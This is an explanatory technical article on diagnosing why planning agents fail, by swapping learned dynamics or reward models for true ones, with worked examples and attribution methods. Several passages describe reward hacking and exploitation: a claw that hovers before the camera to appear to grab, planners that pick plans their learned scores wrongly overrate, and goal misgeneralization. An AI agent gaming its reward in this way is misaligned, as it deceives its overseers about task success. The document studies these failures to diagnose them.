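# Swapping learned dynamics and rewards for true ones to explain why planning agents fail

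## What question does swapping in a true component answer?

A planning agent is a program that chooses actions by predicting their outcomes. It uses the dynamics to predict the next state from the current state and an action, and the reward to score the predicted outcomes. In chess, the rules supply both. For a robot arm, or a video game played from the screen, engineers usually have to train neural networks on recorded experience for one or both, and a trained network is never exactly right. So when such an agent does badly, especially when it does worse the more it searches, either part could be at fault. A component swap is an experiment to find out which. The experimenter replaces one learned component with the true one (such as the simulator's own physics, or the rule that decides whether the task counts as done), keeps everything else the same, and runs the agent again.

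A small experiment from October 2026 shows the kind of puzzle that calls for swapping in a true component. In *When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models*, Chen (2026) used PushT, a simulated task in which the agent moves a dot around a plane to push a T-shaped block into a target pose. The agent plans by repeatedly revising a draft sequence of actions to improve its predicted score. Chen replayed the first ten commands of each run, so that every comparison began from the same history, and then gave the next planning decision 4, 8 or 12 updates and all later decisions 8. Eight starting scenes and two related dynamics networks gave 16 contexts. The agent succeeded in 9 of them with 4 updates, in 8 with 8 updates and in 7 with 12.

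That difference is tiny, and it comes entirely from scene 18651. In the other seven scenes, the extra updates didn't change whether the agent succeeded at any task. Chen's agent uses a planning cost, where lower is better. Yet in scene 18651, with both dynamics networks, the agent succeeded with the plan that had the higher predicted cost and failed with the one that had the lower. With one network, 4 updates found a plan with a cost of 19.68, and the agent succeeded at command 25. With 8 or 12 updates, the cost fell to 10.29, and the agent used all 50 commands without succeeding. With the other network, the agent succeeded after choosing a plan that cost 21.69 and failed after choosing one that cost 7.55.

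Chen lists several possible causes of the failure. The dynamics may have predicted wrongly, or the planning cost may measure closeness to the goal in a way that doesn't track success. The cause may also be the contact between pusher and block, how far ahead the agent looks, actions unlike any in the training data, or later planning decisions. Chen doesn't choose among them, arguing that one example cannot support a general mechanism and that doing so would take more matched examples or "a controlled change to the objective/predictor model". Swapping in a true component is one such change.

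### One planning step

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduced the family that Chen's dynamics networks belong to. A network called the encoder turns a camera image into a short list of numbers, an embedding, which serves as the current state. It also turns a picture of the goal into an embedding. The planner proposes candidate action sequences. For each candidate, the dynamics network predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and the first action, then uses that prediction and the second action to predict the embedding after that, and so on to the end of the sequence. The planning cost is the squared distance between the last predicted embedding and the goal's embedding. The planner chooses a sequence with a low cost, the agent executes some or all of it, and the process repeats with a new camera image.

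Control engineers call this loop of acting, observing and replanning model predictive control. It helps because each new picture removes the error that has built up in the predictions. Designers choose how often to replan. The agent from Maes and colleagues executes all 25 planned commands before looking again, while Chen's agent looks again after five.

The planner uses distance to the goal picture as its reward, which is only a proxy for success at the task. PushT counts a run as a success when the combined position error of pusher and block is under 20 units and the block's angle is within 20 degrees of the target. The planner doesn't use this rule. In one of Chen's failed runs, the block's angle was close enough to the target but the combined position error was too large.

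Other planners have a reward in the more ordinary sense, a network that predicts how many points each imagined step would earn. They often have a value function as well, a learned estimate of the reward still to come after the last imagined step. It saves the planner from having to look further ahead, as Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, explain. The score of a plan then looks like this, in the version that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, use for their agent MuZero:

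G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_H + γ^H·v

The r's are the predicted rewards at each of H imagined steps, v is the value function's estimate at the last step, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count less.

### How planners search, and how much

A planner can't try every action sequence, so it needs a search method. The cross-entropy method (CEM) suits continuous actions such as pushes and joint movements. It samples a batch of random action sequences, scores them all, keeps the best few, and samples the next batch around those. For PushT, Maes and colleagues sample 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30, and run up to 30 rounds, or up to 9,000 sequences per decision. Even then, CEM is not guaranteed to find the best plan.

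Tree search suits games with a fixed set of moves. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form as random sampling that stores statistics about actions, so that each round makes better-informed choices than the last. In MuZero, each simulation starts from the current state and follows moves already in the tree. It favours moves with a high average score, plus a bonus for those that a policy network gives high probability and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new state. The dynamics network predicts that state and its reward, and another network estimates its value. The simulation then updates the averages along its path. Schrittwieser and colleagues run 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

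The search budget is the number of candidates, rounds of refinement or simulations a planner uses, and the planning horizon is how many steps ahead it predicts. In the PushT planner of Maes and colleagues, the budget is 9,000 sequences and the horizon is 25 commands, and an engineer can change either without changing the other. A longer horizon gives prediction errors more steps in which to accumulate. A bigger budget doesn't lengthen the predictions, but it gives the planner more chances to find a plan for which some learned component is wrong. Chen changed the budget and held the horizon fixed. The two are harder to separate in tree search, where more simulations usually make the tree deeper as well as wider. For example, Moerland and colleagues count the budget of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, as 1,600 simulated lines of play of about 200 moves each. That comes to roughly 320,000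 calls to the dynamics per decision, a total that depends on both the number of simulations and their length.

More search usually helps, or at least does no harm, though Chen's scene might suggest otherwise. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that wider search and more frequent replanning both raise success with the same learned score. Sometimes extra search makes no difference. In one comparison in *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), a planner that scored 2,400 sequences and one that scored 9,000 both succeeded 96% of the time.

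A collapse, meaning a fall in true performance as the budget or the horizon grows, is the less common case. Results from MuZero show how much it depends on the setting. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that play kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. Averaged over 57 Atari games, the gains stopped at about 100 simulations and performance then dipped slightly. In Ms. Pacman, according to *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), performance dropped once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the predicted values had accumulated. The drop alone doesn't identify the cause.

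### Exploitation

A harder search might backfire because a planner looks for the plans its learned components rate most highly, and some plans get high ratings because the components are wrong about them. This is called exploitation, and *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a selection effect, which is different from running into an unfamiliar situation.

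Suppose all candidate plans are equally good, and each one's learned score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 10 candidates will look about 1.5 better than it is, and the best-looking of 10,000 about 3.9 better, even though the networks are the same in both cases. Real plans differ in quality, so a wider search also finds better plans, and whether the agent gains or loses depends on which effect is larger. Errors in real networks are also correlated. They tend to be large in the same places, away from the training data, and *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that optimization can lower the planning cost while moving the plan into those places.

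*Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives the example of a simulated robot that must open a door. CEM's lowest-cost plan had a predicted cost of 0.79, and the door was predicted to swing open as in the goal picture. When the simulator ran the plan, the door opened much less far, and the cost of the real outcome was 1.67. A known solution that does reach the goal had a predicted cost of 1.00, so the planner ranked it below the plan that failed. Since the same cost function produced both 0.79 and 1.67, the gap comes from the dynamics.

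A planner can also exploit errors in a learned reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that was trained to grab a ball, with rewards based on human judgments of its behaviour. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. The claw used a trained policy with no explicit planner, but a planner with perfect physics and a reward learned from the same judgments could choose the same behaviour, because the reward would score the claw's position wrongly even though the planner predicted it correctly.

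### Two faults that look alike

Ngo and colleagues consider a planner that uses learned dynamics and a learned reward and fails in situations unlike its training. An engineer who has to fix it needs to know whether the dynamics or the reward is at fault. Better dynamics will probably help if the dynamics are the weak point, but they could make matters worse if the reward is systematically biased, because the agent would then plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

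*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a game-playing agent trained on levels where the coin was always in the same place. When the coin was moved, the agent could still get through the level well, but it went to the wrong spot. The paper argues that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, since an agent that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

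Faulty dynamics and a faulty reward can produce the same behaviour. A tennis player who hits the ball into the net presumably wanted it to go over. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, built a method on the idea that actions that look poor in the real world may be close to optimal under a person's mistaken beliefs about how the world works. In their study, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and dynamics inferred from the players' actions explained those actions better than the game's real physics did. Standard methods for inferring reward from behaviour assume that the person has the physics right, and in simulated tests they recovered the wrong reward when that assumption was false.

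Reddy and colleagues note that if they watch someone perform only one task, they can explain any behaviour by supposing the person believes that every action leads straight to the best possible state. They got around this by using several tasks whose rewards they already knew, or by assuming that the person's beliefs stay close to the real physics. AI systems pose much the same difficulty. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal may often bring incompetent behaviour with it, which makes the two hard to tell apart in practice. Wang and colleagues say that a final collision or a low score cannot by itself establish which part of the system failed first.

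### Changing one part

An experimenter can replace one part of a planning agent. For example, *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor in a LeWorldModel-style planner with the environment's true dynamics. The simulator computed the true outcome of each candidate action sequence, and the planner measured its distance to the goal embedding as before, with the same CEM budget. The swap changed the predictions that went into the cost but not how the cost was calculated.

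Swapping in a true component shows whether the agent would still have failed if that component had been right and nothing else had changed. In Chen's scene, this would mean planning the contested decision again with 4, 8 and 12 updates, using the simulator's physics in place of the predictor. If the plan from 12 updates still led to failure, errors in the predictor could not be the whole explanation. The other swap keeps the learned dynamics and scores the predicted outcomes with the true reward. Together, the two swaps give four combinations of learned and true components to compare.

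Swapping in a true component requires an agent with a separate learned component to replace. Ngo and colleagues use PlaNet, a planning agent from 2018, as an example because it has separate learned models for the current state, the dynamics and the reward. In LeWorldModel, the equivalent of the reward is a distance computed from the encoder's output. In both cases, the "learned reward" is a module its designers can identify, which is narrower than a goal in the everyday sense. An agent that consists of a single network may also pursue something consistently, but it has no reward module to replace.

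## What do the four combinations of learned and true components show?

Suppose an agent has learned a dynamics model and a separate reward model. An experimenter who also has the simulator and the task's true reward function can build four planners by pairing either version of the dynamics with either version of the reward.

| | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned dynamics** | The agent as built | A network predicts the outcomes and the task's rule scores them |
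| **True dynamics** | The simulator computes the outcomes and the learned reward scores them | The simulator computes the outcomes and the task's rule scores them |

The experimenter runs each combination, or cell, on the same tasks with the same search method, at several search budgets. The agent carries out the chosen plan, and the experimenter scores the result with the true reward, even if the planner used the learned reward to choose the plan. The planner's own score is unsuitable because a planner that exploits its learned reward gets excellent scores from it.

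J(d, r, B) is a planner's average true performance with dynamics d, reward r and search budget B. For example, J(true, learned, B) is the performance of a planner that uses the simulator's dynamics and the learned reward.

### Effects, interactions and budgets

Swapping in the true dynamics has two effects, one for each reward it might join:

With the learned reward: J(true, learned, B) − J(learned, learned, B)

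With the true reward: J(true, true, B) − J(learned, true, B)

The true reward likewise has one effect with the learned dynamics and another with the true dynamics:

With the learned dynamics: J(learned, true, B) − J(learned, learned, B)

With the true dynamics: J(true, true, B) − J(true, learned, B)

If the two effects of a swap differ, the components interact. The size of the interaction is

I(B) = J(true, true, B) − J(learned, true, B) − J(true, learned, B) + J(learned, learned, B)

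and it comes out the same whichever component one starts from. When I is zero, a swap gains the same amount whatever the other component is. When it is positive, fixing one component gains more once the other is right. When it is negative, the two repairs overlap, and the second adds less than it would have added alone.

All of this describes a single budget. A collapse is a change between budgets, so explaining one takes a further subtraction. For the true dynamics, with the learned reward left in place, the change in the effect from a small budget B₁ to a large one B₂ is

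[J(true, learned, B₂) − J(learned, learned, B₂)] − [J(true, learned, B₁) − J(learned, learned, B₁)]

Rearranged, this is the fall in performance of the agent as built, minus the fall that remains after the swap. Some invented success rates show why it matters:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned | 60% | 40% |
| True reward only | 90% | 70% |
| True dynamics only | 62% | 62% |

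The learned dynamics account for the points the agent loses when it searches more. It loses 20 points with both components learned and the same 20 with the true reward, but none with the true dynamics. The learned reward lowers the agent's score at every budget. At the large budget, the true reward adds 30 points and the true dynamics add 22, so someone who tested only that budget would probably conclude that the reward was the main problem.

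These differences are also noisier than the success rates they are calculated from. With 50 independent runs per cell and success near 50%, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, and a contrast that adds and subtracts four such rates has a standard error of about 14 points.

Swapping one component at one budget supports a narrower conclusion. When *IMWM* gave a planner the true dynamics and found little improvement, it concluded only that the predictor's accuracy was not the bottleneck under the original cost and budget. The next example shows how much a different reward could change the result.

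### When every score is a little wrong

In a simple example, a planner draws N plans at random, where N is its search budget, scores them all and carries out the one with the highest score. The plans' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Learned dynamics add an independent, normally distributed error with variance 1 to each plan's score, and a learned reward adds another with variance 4. True components add no error.

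To work out how good the chosen plan is on average, we can treat planning as picking the highest of several noisy scores, a general problem that Arbuzov (2026) works through in *Decision System Engineering*. The total error variance, σ², is 0, 1, 4 or 5, depending on the cell.

First, a high score is partly luck. The scores have variance 1 + σ², of which only 1 comes from true value, so a plan with score s has an expected true value of s/(1 + σ²). Second, the highest of N scores averages m(N)·√(1 + σ²), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

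m(N) = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a draw below z. Dividing the expected top score by 1 + σ² gives the expected true value of the choice:

J = m(N) / √(1 + σ²)

Numerically, m is 1.54 for 10 plans, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, which fills in the cells:

| Dynamics | Reward | Error variance | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
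| True | True | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Learned | True | 1 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| True | Learned | 4 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.45 |
| Learned | Learned | 5 | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.32 |
| **Interaction** | | | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

The errors are independent and simply add up in the score, and yet the components interact. At N = 1,000, replacing the learned dynamics gains 0.13 if the reward is learned and 0.95 if the reward is true. It removes the same amount of error variance both times. But the planner uses scores only to pick a winner, and performance depends on the error variance through 1/√(1 + σ²), a curve that is steep near zero and flattens out. Once a noisy reward has scrambled the ranking, a little less noise from the dynamics seldom changes which plan comes out on top. (Turning off a radio makes more difference in a library than beside a running lorry.)

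An experimenter who swapped in the true dynamics but kept the learned reward would see performance go from 1.32 to 1.45, and might conclude that the learned dynamics were good enough. But once someone corrected the reward, the learned dynamics would become the main obstacle.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found something similar in a real planner. In the TwoRoom task, an agent has to get around a small map with a dividing wall and a door. Singh replaced the usual planning cost, distance between embeddings, with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images. For goals 100 steps away, this raised success from 26% to 98% with one set of LeWorldModel weights, but only from 14% to 34% with another set, whose predictor was less accurate. The new cost scored predicted embeddings, and it was less reliable when these drifted away from anything the encoder produces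 for real images.

A simpler cost, the distance between positions decoded from the embeddings, raised success from 26% to 88% with one set of weights and from 14% to 70% with the other. These gains, 62 and 56 points, are nearly equal, so the size of the interaction depended heavily on which cost Singh used. The comparison differs slightly from the four-cell design because both new costs are learned, the two sets of weights differ in their encoders as well as their predictors, and Singh trained the step estimate somewhat differently for the second set. Still, it would have been a mistake to measure the gain from a better cost with one predictor and expect the same gain with the other.

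Errors in real planners also combine differently than in the example. A learned reward is applied to whatever state the dynamics predict, so the two errors need not add up even in the score. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, starts from a standard bound on the error in a plan's predicted value, with one term for reward errors in real states and another for dynamics errors. The dynamics term assumes the worst possible reward error whenever the predicted state is wrong. This is too pessimistic, because a wrong state does no harm if its assigned reward matches what the agent would really have earned. For deterministic environments and action sequences that don't react to the state, Talvitie proves a tighter bound that has no separate dynamics term and compares the reward in each imagined state with the reward in the real state at the same step. By the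 same logic, when the dynamics are flawed, using the true reward can give worse results than using a learned one.

### More disappointment, but no collapse

Every row in the table rises from left to right because each is m(N) multiplied by a constant, and m(N) always grows with N. More search therefore helps even the planner with two learned components, but the errors in those components make search much less productive. That planner does worse with 1,000 plans than the planner with two true components does with ten.

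With both components learned, the planner's forecast of its own results gets worse as N grows, even though its performance improves. The winning plan's average score rises from 3.77 at N = 10 to 7.94 at N = 1,000, while its true value rises from 0.63 to 1.32. Both the overestimate and the true value more than double. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this kind of disappointment its name.

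The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures from a faulty simulation. For three options whose true values are 1 apart, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%.

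*Search or Scoring?* applies the argument to planners by writing a plan's predicted cost as the cost of its real outcome plus a prediction error. If the errors are independent of the real costs and have a typical size σ, the real cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best available plan by at most 2σ√(2 log N) on average. Only the part of the error that varies from plan to plan affects which plan is chosen, so a reward network that scores everything three points too high makes the same choices as one that doesn't.

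The optimizer's curse therefore cannot by itself explain a collapse, even though a growing gap between predicted and real performance often accompanies one. A swap's effect can also grow without a collapse. In the table, the gain from swapping in the true reward while keeping the learned dynamics grows from 0.46 at N = 10 to 0.97 at N = 1,000. An experimenter has to check that J(learned, learned, B) really falls before attributing the fall to the learned components.

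This reassuring result extends to some distributions besides the normal, but not to all. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a similar case, in which the planner takes any option that scores above a threshold and the threshold keeps rising. If the errors are independent of true value and very large ones are rare enough, as they are with normal errors, the expected true value of the choice grows without limit, provided true value has no upper limit. If the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common, and true value doesn't, the expected true value falls back to the average of all options, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error.

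Picking the best of a fixed number of options, N, may be safer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that it avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, because the score it can reach grows only as a power of log N.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems not to hold in practice. But a fall in success on some tasks isn't enough to show that errors are dependent, as an experiment in *Search or Scoring?* illustrates. For each of 168 simulated robot-arm tasks, the experimenters took 30 action sequences from demonstrations and had a planner choose the one with the lowest predicted cost from random subsets of different sizes. Larger subsets raised success from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked the sequences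 most accurately, and lowered it from 42% to 32% on those where it ranked them least accurately. But the experimenters grouped the tasks by ranking accuracy afterwards, and independent errors will produce bad rankings on some tasks by chance. Over all 168 tasks, the planner's choice succeeded 50% of the time, against 45% for a random sequence. Independent normal errors cannot lower the average over all tasks, so, as Arbuzov notes, they don't explain experiments in which true performance peaks and then declines as N grows.

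### One bad plan in a thousand

A modified example shows a collapse. The learned reward scores almost every plan correctly, but one plan in 1,000 has a true value of 0, and the learned reward rates it above all the rest. The learned dynamics make no errors that matter.

If a batch of N plans contains a bad one, the planner picks it and earns 0. Otherwise it picks the best plan in the batch, which is worth m(N) on average. The chance of at least one bad plan is 1 − 0.999^N, so with the learned reward

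J = 0.999^N · m(N)

The true reward gives the bad plan its proper score of 0, and the planner almost always finds something better.

| Budget | Chance of a bad plan in the batch | Both cells with the learned reward | Both cells with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| N = 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| N = 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |

With the learned reward, performance rises, peaks between 100 and 200 plans, and then falls. An experimenter who stopped at 100 plans would have seen no sign of a problem. With 1,000 plans, the planner does worse than with 10. It also does worse than the first example's planner with true dynamics and a learned reward (1.45), even though that reward was wrong about every plan and this one is exactly right about 99.9% of them. A reward's average accuracy on randomly chosen plans is a poor guide to what a planner will find when it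 searches for the highest score.

The learned reward causes the collapse. Swapping in the true dynamics changes nothing at any budget, and the interaction is zero. Swapping in the true reward gains 0.02 at the smallest budget, 0.24 at 100 plans, and 2.05 at 1,000. From 100 plans to 1,000, that effect grows by 1.81, which is more than the agent's fall of 1.08 because the agent with the true reward improves by 0.73. The growth in the effect is therefore 168% of the collapse, so showing the curves themselves is clearer than reporting a share.

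Suppose instead that the learned dynamics wrongly predict that one worthless plan in 1,000 leads to a wonderful outcome, and that either reward would correctly give that outcome a very high score if it happened. The numbers are the same as before but in different cells. Both planners with learned dynamics rise from 1.52 to 2.27, then fall to 1.19, while both with true dynamics reach 3.24. Using the true reward doesn't prevent this failure, because it scores the outcome that the dynamics wrongly predict.

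CEM would probably find such plans sooner than these figures suggest. The simple planner draws every plan independently, but CEM samples again around its best-scored plans, so once it draws a plan from an overrated region, later rounds can fill with plans from that region.

### Which component gets the credit?

An experimenter can divide the gap between the learned agent and the one with both true components by replacing the dynamics and the reward one at a time and attributing each gain to the component just replaced. The two gains always add up to the whole gap, but their sizes can depend on which component is replaced first.

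In the first example, with 1,000 plans, the total gap is 1.92. Swapping in the true dynamics first attributes 0.13 of it to the dynamics and 1.79 to the reward. Swapping in the true reward first attributes 0.97 to the reward and 0.95 to the dynamics. The dynamics therefore account for 7% or half of the gap, depending on the order of the swaps.

Analysts have met this problem wherever they replace inputs one at a time. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes it in financial forecasting, and *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) in explaining why a data distribution has shifted. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, an idea from the theory of cooperative games: work out each component's gain in every possible order and take the average. With two components there are two orders, and the four cells already contain both. The averaged credit for the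 dynamics is

½ [J(true, learned, B) − J(learned, learned, B)] + ½ [J(true, true, B) − J(learned, true, B)]

and the formula for the reward has the same form. Each component gets its effect on the agent as built, plus half the interaction. In the first example, this gives 0.54 to the dynamics and 1.38 to the reward.

The average can hide whether a failure needs both components to be wrong, which is what an engineer most needs to know. Two more versions of the bad plan, again with a budget of 1,000, show the difference. In the first, the collapse happens only when both components are wrong. The learned dynamics predict an impossible state for one worthless plan in 1,000, and the learned reward gives that state an enormous score. The true dynamics would never predict that state, and the true reward would give it a score of zero. In the second version, the faults are separate. The learned dynamics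 overrate one worthless plan in 1,000, and the learned reward overrates a different one.

| | Joint fault | Separate faults |
|---|---|---|
| Both learned | 1.19 | 0.44 |
| True dynamics only | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| True reward only | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| Both true | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Interaction | −2.05 | 1.30 |
| Gain from the first swap, either component | 2.05 | 0.75 |
| Gain from the second swap | 0 | 2.05 |
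| Averaged credit for each component | 1.02 | 1.40 |

With the joint fault, whichever component the experimenter replaces first gets all the credit. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives an investment example with the same structure, in which the average splits the credit equally. With separate faults, the component replaced second gets most of the credit, although the two faults are equally bad. The average again splits it equally, so the report would read "half dynamics, half reward" in both cases, although the sign of the interaction differs. An engineer with the joint fault only has to fix one component, whichever is easier, while one with separate faults has to fix both.

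A similar loss of detail appears in real data on language-model agents. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent parts, each switched on or off. The same arithmetic applies, although these parts were not learned and true versions of a planner's components. On a question-answering test with a small model, the averaged credit for self-reflection, an instruction to the model to check its own work, was almost nothing (+0.004). But adding self-reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.212, while adding it to one that had tools and a reasoning format raised the score from 0.217 to 0.271. When Liu repeated these combinations with ten random seeds, the harm remained (0.233 to 0.193) but the benefit nearly vanished (0.215 to 0.220), so a single run is weak evidence of an interaction.

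Interactions between parts don't always dominate, either. In the same data, Liu found that a formula giving each part a fixed contribution explained 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations. It also predicted left-out combinations better than a formula that added interactions between pairs of parts.

The number of combinations in a full design doubles with each added component. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) needed 16 combinations for four replaceable modules of a language-model agent, and ten components would need 1,024. Dynamics and reward give only four combinations at each budget, so leaving some out saves little work compared with the information lost. For example, if an experimenter swaps in only the true reward and the collapse disappears, the learned reward may have caused the collapse alone or only in combination with the learned dynamics.

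### Reading the curves

The table below gives the conclusion each pattern supports for the tasks and budgets tested. "Falls" means that true performance drops by more than chance would explain as the search budget grows.

| What the curves do | What an experimenter may conclude |
|---|---|
| No cell falls, but the cells differ | There is no collapse to explain. The gaps show how much each component's errors cost. |
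| Both cells with the learned reward fall, and both with the true reward hold up | Errors in the learned reward cause the collapse, whichever dynamics the planner uses. |
| Both cells with the learned dynamics fall, and both with the true dynamics hold up | Errors in the learned dynamics cause the collapse, whichever reward the planner uses. |
| Only the agent as built falls | The collapse needs errors in both components. Fixing either one prevents it. |
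| Every cell falls except the one with both components true | Either component's errors can cause a collapse without the other's. Fixing one is not enough. |
| A swap makes the fall smaller but doesn't remove it | The replaced component contributes. Its share may depend on the order of the swaps. |
| All four cells fall | The collapse doesn't require errors in either component. Something the cells share, such as the search method, can cause it. |
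| The agent as built holds up, but a cell with one true component falls | The learned component that the experimenter removed had been compensating for errors in the one that stayed. |

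## What does a valid swap require?

These conclusions hold only if neighbouring cells differ in exactly one component. This is hard to arrange because replacing a network with a simulator can also change what information the planner has about the current state, how it scores plans, or how much it searches.

### Resetting the simulator

To plan with the true dynamics, an agent has to try thousands of action sequences from its current state, so the simulator has to return to exactly that state after each one. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, did this for simulated robot-arm tasks. Their program saves the full state, runs one sequence, and restores the state before trying the next. It restores the state once more before the agent carries out the actions it chose.

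If candidate plans start from slightly different states, the planner may prefer one only because it had a better start. *Two Actions from One State* (2026) restores the goal, the positions and velocities of everything in the scene, the contacts between objects, the flags that mark an episode as over, and the controller's internal state. When it replayed actions from 200 saved states of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the joint positions and velocities matched to within rounding error.

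Reacher is an easy case because the arm doesn't push anything. When objects touch, a physics engine may keep information from earlier steps that isn't part of the state a user can save. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* that PhysX, the engine behind several robot benchmarks, can't restore a saved state exactly once bodies are in contact. The restored runs drift from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. Zhou and colleagues therefore rebuild each episode from its first step, which reproduces it bit for bit.

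*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does the same for PushT. Before simulating each candidate, it resets a second simulator and replays every action the agent has taken so far. In a 200-step episode with a new plan every 25 steps, replaying for every candidate takes 4.5 times as many simulator steps as restoring a saved state would.

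### The PushT test that failed

A valid swap requires restoring the simulator's state correctly. *IMWM* reports its swap to the true dynamics for two tasks but leaves out PushT, where this requirement failed. PushT runs on Pymunk, a 2D physics engine that caches recent contacts between objects. In the first attempt the cache leaked, which made the restored states wrong, so *IMWM* labels the results invalid.

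The second attempt fixed the leak, but it also used a workaround that changed the physics by stopping the engine from keeping contact information between steps. The ordinary planner's success rate fell from 94% to 30%, even though it used learned dynamics and no true components. The run with the true dynamics triggered many engine warnings and ended after almost nine hours without producing a success rate.

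Suppose the agent had finished with 80% using the true dynamics. They would seem to hurt the agent compared with 94% and help it compared with 30%. Neither comparison would be fair, because the 94% comes from different physics and the 30% comes from a network predicting physics absent from its training data.

An experimenter can change the physics safely by changing it for every cell and checking that the change is small. In *pico-WAM*, Pandya (2026) rebuilt PushT's physics at every step to make replays exact, and used this version for all agents in the main study. The block's replayed movements agreed to within 0.53 pixels in 99% of cases. Pandya also ran some of the trained agents in the original version of the task.

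### What a simulator can give away

An exact copy of the simulator's current state may contain information that the agent couldn't have. You et al. start every episode with all velocities at zero because the planner initially sees only a single image, which doesn't show motion. Otherwise, the simulator's copy would include velocities that the learned dynamics lack, and part of the gain from the swap would come from knowing the present better rather than from predicting the future better.

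A valid swap must also avoid revealing random outcomes to the planner in advance. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) uses the simulator as the dynamics in tasks where movement can be random or a door may be locked. The planner simulates 64 futures, each with its own random noise. Until lamps in the room have shown which door is locked, each future also picks the locked door at random. If the simulations had reused the real episode's random numbers and locked door, the planner would have had information it could not yet have observed.

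Simulators also have bugs. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot that correctly places a can in a basket, after which PhysX wrongly detects an overlap and throws the can out at 22 metres per second. On five container tasks, 40 of one control model's 44 failures included such a glitch. A planner that used this simulator as its dynamics could foresee the glitches and avoid them, and its higher score would look like evidence against the learned dynamics. This is legitimate for diagnosing benchmark scores, since the benchmark counts those failures, but it is little help in predicting how the agent would do with real cans.

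### Connecting the components

The learned reward has to be able to read the simulator's states, and the true reward has to be able to read predicted ones. In a planner that works with embeddings, the simulator's output is in the wrong form. You and colleagues convert it as follows:

1. Copy the state of the current episode into a second simulator.
2. Run the candidate's actions there.
3. Render the final frame as the agent's camera would see it.
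4. Turn the frame into an embedding with the agent's own encoder, unchanged.
5. Score the embedding with the agent's usual planning cost.

The first four steps replace the learned predictor, and the fifth is the same as before. If an experimenter skips the rendering and encoding and scores the simulator's state directly, the reward changes along with the dynamics. In the study by Alrasheed and colleagues, for example, the learned planner used the cosine distance between embeddings, while the simulator planner used the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. They can still compare near and far targets within the simulator, because the score stays the same, but they can't attribute a difference between the two planners to prediction errors alone.

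The opposite conversion is harder, because PushT's success rule needs physical positions and an embedding doesn't give them directly. Pandya's agent has a readout, a layer trained to recover physical positions from the embedding, so that one formula can score both predicted and simulated states. The readout makes errors, and a cell labelled "true reward" will include them. An experimenter can measure some of that error by applying the readout to embeddings of real frames with known positions, but the readout may do worse on predicted embeddings.

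An agent can also use one component in more than one place. Pandya's agent uses its dynamics twice. A policy network proposes a plan by acting in imagined states, and then the planner predicts the outcomes of 256 candidates to score them. Using the simulator only to predict the candidates' outcomes raised average coverage, the share of the target that the block covers at its best moment, by 12.2 percentage points. Using it only to propose the plan brought no detectable gain. Pandya calls the successful change "exact scoring", but it swapped the dynamics and left the scoring formula unchanged. A reader who took it for a swap of the reward would blame the wrong component.

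### Keeping the search the same

Both planners should get the same number of evaluations, as in *Search or Scoring?*, rather than the same number of seconds. A simulator is usually slower than a network, so in equal time the planner using the simulator tries fewer plans, which puts it at a disadvantage unrelated to its predictions.

Software differences can matter too. *IMWM* evaluated its new planner with a different program from the one used for its published baseline, so it reran the baseline in the new program on three sets of 50 episodes. Success went from 68% to 66% on one set, stayed at 64% on another and went from 88% to 90% on the third, a change of at most one episode per set.

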